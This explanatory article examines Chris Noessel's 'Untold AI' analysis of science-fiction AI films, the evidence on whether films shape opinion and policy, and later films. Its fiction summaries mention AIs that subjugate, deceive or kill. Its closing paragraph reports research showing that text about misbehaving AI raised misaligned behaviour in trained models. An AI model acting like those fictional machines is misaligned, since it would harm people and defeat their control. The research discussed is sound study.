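Most of the poster is a Sankey diagram with four columns, which list the shows, takeaways, imperatives and manifestos from left to right. A reader might start at *Colossus*, follow a coloured line to "AI will seek to subjugate us", continue to the imperative that AI must be valid, and finish at a manifesto that calls for this. The ten award winners are at the top of the first column.

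The poster prints takeaways in larger type when more shows share them. Each takeaway's colour indicates how severe it is, so viewers can see from the lines leaving a film whether its message about AI is mostly hopeful or mostly grim. The imperatives have the colours of the five groups from the June post. Manifestos with more imperatives take up more space, and each manifesto's lines form two bundles, one for the imperatives that appear on screen and one for those that do not.

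In the middle of the diagram, a line joins each takeaway to any imperative it matches, fading from one colour into the other. The pure-fiction takeaways and the missing imperatives are at the bottom of their respective columns, with no lines attached.

Below the columns, five pie charts show the share of each group's imperatives that is missing. Each chart has a caption giving a possible reason. If the charts follow the June lists, the one for an accurate cultural narrative is a solid circle, because Noessel had found none of that group's imperatives on screen. A strip along the bottom has pictures of the ten winners and shows the number of AI shows over time, the countries that produced them, and how positive or negative they were over the years.

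For the poster, Noessel also added Google's AI Principles, which the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had published the month before. He added the Juvet Agenda too, which he had left out in May, and repeated that he had co-written it. The Juvet Agenda was the best-connected manifesto, but this is weak evidence of its quality, since Noessel alone decided what it was connected to.

The number of missing imperatives rose from 27 to 29, which *Untold AI* does not explain. The new item that AI will enable or require new models of governance cannot have caused the increase, because Noessel found "a fair number of movies" to match it.

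Noessel did not include governance in the takeaways he drew up in the spring. He noticed that several films were about it only after he came across the subject in the Juvet Agenda. If he had also gone back through the survey looking for liability law or equal benefits, he might have found films about those too, which would have closed some of the 29 gaps.

Noessel conceded that tracing a film through to a manifesto on the poster is possible but quite difficult without a very high-resolution copy. He offered large prints through the online shop Redbubble so that people could follow the lines with a finger, and recommended the smaller of two sizes only to those with good eyesight. He also imagined an interactive version that would fade out everything unconnected to the item under the cursor, but he lacked the money, or the time and programming skill, to make it.

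### Later versions and reception

In Sci-fi interfaces' *Sci-fi interface interview with Sebastian Sadowski* (2018), published on 16 July, Noessel introduced Sadowski, a Berlin designer who had emailed him to ask if he could visualise the analysis. Noessel promised to show the result the next day.

A visualisation based on Noessel's analysis, *Stories about A.I. in 100+ years of sci-fi movies*, later appeared on the website of the Information is Beautiful Awards, which honour such work. The entry credits Sebastian Luehr with the design and Noessel with the data analysis, and lists no prize. Luehr shares a first name and a profession with Sebastian Sadowski, but neither the interview nor the entry connects them, so they could well be two people.

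Luehr's description concentrates on which forms of AI appear in the films, whether the stories are positive or negative, and which of them tend to occur together. It repeats Noessel's question about what people should do about AI right now but does not mention the manifestos or the missing stories. The title also overstates the period Noessel surveyed, which was 91 years, from 1927 to 2018.

Noessel recorded a talk about the project for the Media, Arts and Design conference on 19 June 2020. He was still speaking on the subject in 2023, when the UXLX design conference advertised a session, for designers rather than screenwriters, on which screen AI fits the science and which is pure fiction. Its description included questions about how screen AI had affected their optimism about the technology and how they would vote on AI policy.

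It is hard to tell how many people the poster reached. The magazine *Amazing Stories* reposted a headline calling *Untold AI* the infographic that "broke the internet", but the repost includes no figures for views, shares or sales.

At least one storyteller, Scott Kellogg, who draws a science-fiction comic strip, responded with a long comment under the video of the 2020 talk. He argued that nearly all fictional AIs are stand-ins for one type of human, the nerd. In his view, nerds often consider themselves an authority and allow no disagreement, which is why an AI like Colossus becomes a tyrant once it has power. He said they are also often outsiders who want to join human society, which is why so many fictional robots want to be human. He proposed the dog as a better model, since dogs are loyal to people and happy not to be human. His comment was about how to characterize an AI and did not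 address any of the missing imperatives.

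## Since 2018: Whether stories shape opinion and policy, and whether the gaps have closed

Noessel's reason for giving the advice assumes that films change what people think about AI, and that what people think changes what governments do. He offered no evidence for either claim in 2018, but there is now some for both.

### What viewers take from films

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction shapes opinion on autonomous weapons, which campaigners for a ban call "killer robots". The campaigners' opponents complain that the name frightens people by reminding them of films. In Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe their survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked half the respondents which science-fiction hits they had seen and then asked for their views on the weapons. They asked the other half the same questions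 in the reverse order. They also tested whether the name "killer robots" changed people's answers.

Neither the name nor the reminder of science fiction made a significant difference across the whole sample. Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans.

This suggests reminding fans of films can harden their views. It doesn't show that the films gave them those views, since people who are uneasy about machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, though people don't always know where their opinions come from.

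A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found the opposite tendency among viewers for a different technology, uploading human minds to computers, which is on Noessel's pure-fiction list. The researchers measured support on a scale from 0 to 4 and science-fiction viewing in four steps, from hardly ever to nearly every day. After they allowed for age, politics, religion, education and other factors, each step up in viewing went with 0.27 points more support, so the most frequent viewers were about 0.8 points more favourable than people who hardly ever watched. Yet *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds kept as servants and repeatedly electrocuted. Perhaps even a horrible story makes a technology seem exciting, or perhaps people who already like such ideas watch more science fiction.

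Psychologists got closer to establishing cause and effect by showing some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of humanoid robots. That idea could still be wrong, so the result is compatible with Noessel's worry that viewers learn the wrong things.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Noessel's. Films can affect how some people think about a technology, but a writer can't assume that a frightening film will make most viewers more cautious.

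### Films that reached people in power

The best-known case of a film affecting computer policy is *WarGames* (1983), which was in Noessel's survey. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

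The film prompted Reagan's question, but experts had known the answer for years. The computer engineer Willis Ware had warned about the danger in 1967, and the film's writers consulted him about their plot. The film turned a neglected warning into a story that a politician took seriously, which is very close to what Noessel wanted. But officials who already knew about the problem might eventually have got their directive without the film.

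The influence of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, is more doubtful. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. But the White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in 2022, before the film came out, so at most the film added to an existing concern.

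Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, credited the pandemic film *Contagion* (2011) with influencing his decision to order 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine rather than 30 million, although he said it was not his main source of advice. The filmmakers had worked with epidemiologists, so his account is some support for Noessel's view that accurate films are useful.

In all three cases, the person who watched the film already had the power to act. Public opinion and votes, which are central to Noessel's argument, played no obvious part. The cases are also unusual because somebody remembered the film and talked about it, while nobody records the films that presidents watch and forget. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter pointed out that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely study it by observation. To help fill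 this gap, she interviewed leading campaigners on autonomous weapons and attended their events.

James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, evidently thinks the film failed as a warning. *AI might be watching you* (Coyle and Bahr, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen."

### Are the films about AI at all?

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, objects to treating these stories as forecasts. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), she argues that film-makers start with the drama and then invent whatever AI it needs. A story about a machine that passes for human needs a human actor, and a story about total control needs an all-powerful computer. We learn little from either about what engineers can build.

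Hermann reads the machines as metaphors. Data in *Star Trek* stands for anyone who wants others to accept them as an equal. HAL can stand for an organisation that blames human error because it can't admit its own faults. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) gives the example of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a bank clerk never learns what he is accused of. She expects a new film version would replace the court bureaucracy with an inscrutable AI.

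If Hermann is right, Noessel's comparison is flawed from the start because it takes the films literally. A film that he tagged "AI will seek to subjugate us" may really be about dictatorship, in which case it makes little sense to check it against a list of engineering precautions. Noessel partly accepted this when he wrote that some of the pure-fiction stories are really about people, but he still wanted writers to drop them.

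Noessel had already suggested an answer in *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?*, where he based takeaways on what an audience would "reasonably presume", not on what the writer meant. The television series *Pluribus* (2025) shows how far the two can differ. In it, a virus from space joins almost everyone on Earth into one contented mind. Vince Gilligan, who created the series, has said he was not thinking about AI when he came up with the idea, but The Gospel Coalition (2026), a Christian website, describes the series as mostly a commentary on AI.

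Like Noessel, Hermann thinks that literal readings can mislead the public and policymakers. She quotes a House of Lords committee's 2018 complaint that AI in popular culture was "light-years away" from the more mundane reality. But Noessel asked storytellers to change their stories, while Hermann wants audiences to interpret them better and expects accuracy only from science communication.

Better stories may not be enough. Noessel expected better-informed viewers to take *Her* as a warning, but in May 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, greeted the company's new talking assistant by posting the single word "her". Altman knows far more about AI than most viewers, yet he apparently saw the film as something to live up to. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)* (2025) is about this habit among powerful promoters of AI, who profess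 to love science fiction but draw the wrong lessons from it.

The manifestos Noessel compared films against may not be independent of fiction either. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that AI scientists came up with the story that won over Stanley Kubrick when he made *2001*, and that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity's existence has fictional origins. If films and manifestos borrowed from each other, a match between them is weaker evidence that a film got the science right. Fictional origins don't make the idea false, though, as submarines also appeared in fiction before navies relied on them.

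### A different list of missing stories

In the summer of 2020, researchers asked 25 scholars which AI stories were missing. The scholars worked in fields including computing, engineering, literature, education and AI ethics. Like Noessel, they thought the usual stories misled people, but they wanted different replacements.

More than half wanted stories about AI and creativity. They also suggested education, health care, climate change, community life and social justice. Several pointed to AI's unglamorous work on farms, in factories and in supply chains, which storytellers rarely cover. One accepted that many of these would be "boring stories". Noessel made much the same point when he remarked that building things is not cinegenic.

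Noessel's gaps are mostly stories about safeguards, such as accountability and ways of measuring risk, while the scholars' are mostly stories about benefits. Films already had plenty of useful AI servants, but viewers learn little from a robot butler about how AI might help a hospital or a farm. Noessel's broad category could therefore seem well covered while lacking the stories that the scholars found missing. The two lists overlap on jobs, fair distribution of benefits and the need to hear from more people.

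Noessel and the scholars also blamed different causes. Noessel thought audiences and producers knew too little about AI. The scholars were more concerned about who tells the stories, particularly technology companies and a narrow group of mostly white, male writers. On that view, teaching the same writers more about AI would not fully solve the problem.

Noessel checked his impressions against a list of shows, while the scholars only described theirs. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) combined the two approaches. They interviewed technologists, science-fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop to identify important themes, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction.

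### Paying for new stories

Some organisations have tried to get the stories they want by paying for them. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, one of Noessel's sources, ran a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to imagine a hopeful but plausible 2045 in which general AI had existed for at least five years. They wrote a year-by-year timeline from the present and short stories about a day in that world. There is no sign that Noessel's advice inspired the contest.

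The timeline addresses one of Noessel's complaints, that films show a good AI without explaining how it came to be good. It required entrants to explain how everything had turned out well. But the contest produced short stories and artwork rather than films, so entrants did not have to persuade a producer or hold an audience for two hours.

Films commissioned to inform people can also repeat familiar stories. Hermann describes *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), a short film that *The Guardian* presented as part of a series about science. A human actor plays a robot called Günther, who becomes superintelligent and moves to a higher plane while three people argue about how to keep him from turning evil. Hermann thinks the film reinforced clichés about uncontrollable AI instead of informing viewers about the technology.

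### Later films and the gaps

Noessel has not published an updated survey. He said he would redo the analysis only after some time, or if new shows would significantly change his conclusions. He last announced additions for the July 2018 poster, and in July 2026 the newest post about the project on his blog was still the 2020 talk. The readings that follow apply his method to films he has not tagged, and he might well disagree with them.

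*Mercy* (2026) comes closest to the missing story about accountability. A Los Angeles detective wakes up strapped to a chair, accused of murdering his wife. The court will execute him unless he can get an AI judge to lower its estimated probability of his guilt below a threshold within 90 minutes. A viewer could reasonably conclude that no machine should have this power unless a person can overrule it.

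But the detective appeals to the same machine that is trying him, and it becomes more helpful as he uncovers new evidence. Another viewer might conclude that AI judges are fine if they have all the facts. Noessel's standard is generous, since a story only has to show the trouble that a precaution would prevent. By that standard, *Mercy* fills the gap on accountability. It also fills the one on stated confidence, since the whole plot depends on a percentage. It still isn't the story he described in June 2018, in which a human court clears someone after an AI rules against them.

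*M3GAN* (2022) shows bad practice and the bad AI that results, as Noessel suggested. A toy designer builds a robot doll, tests it on her orphaned niece, and instructs it to protect the girl from harm. Her boss wants to sell the doll quickly, and nobody works out what it might do to carry out the instruction before it starts killing people. The film therefore matches the missing imperative about methods to evaluate risk, although the doll's spite towards the end comes more from old stories about evil machines.

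In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the designer now campaigns for government regulation of AI. This brings the story closer to the missing imperatives about legislators and public policy, although most of the film is about a fight with a military robot. The first film took about $180 million worldwide and the sequel about $39 million. The sequel also switched from horror to action, so its poor sales are weak evidence about the appeal of AI policy, but they won't have encouraged producers to try the subject again.

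These films narrow some of the gaps, but they don't deal with liability law or with how a society should share the benefits of AI. It would take a new survey to know whether other films since 2018 have covered these topics.

### What has aged

All of Noessel's manifestos date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT made talking to an AI an everyday activity. A list based on current concerns would probably give more space to AI companions, which The Gospel Coalition describes as already mainstream among teenagers, and to copyright, which Hermann mentioned in 2024. Viewers should now find it easier to follow a plot about the missing imperative on reliability, which removes one of the obstacles Noessel described. In 2018 most viewers had seen only the dependable AIs of film and television, but anyone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact now knows that AI can be unreliable.

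The advice in *Untold AI* to drop stories about AI personhood has aged worse, because it depended on general AI being far off. Today a single AI model can write software, discuss law and compose a song, which is a good part of what Noessel meant by general AI. Utah has already legislated on AI personhood, passing a law in 2024 that stops its public bodies from granting legal personhood to AI.

Hermann thinks robot-rights stories distract from the rights of people, including poorly paid workers who label data or look at violent material so that platforms can remove it. Her objection does not depend on how advanced AI is. A writer could answer it by putting such a worker in the story, which would also bring in the missing subject of AI and labour.

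Noessel considered only human audiences, but language models also learn from text about AI. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The documents were not film scripts, so the experiment did not measure the effect of films such as *The Terminator*. But if screen stories have a similar effect, even scientifically accurate ones may do harm, because most of the shows that Noessel honoured for sticking to the science are about AIs that deceive, control or kill people.
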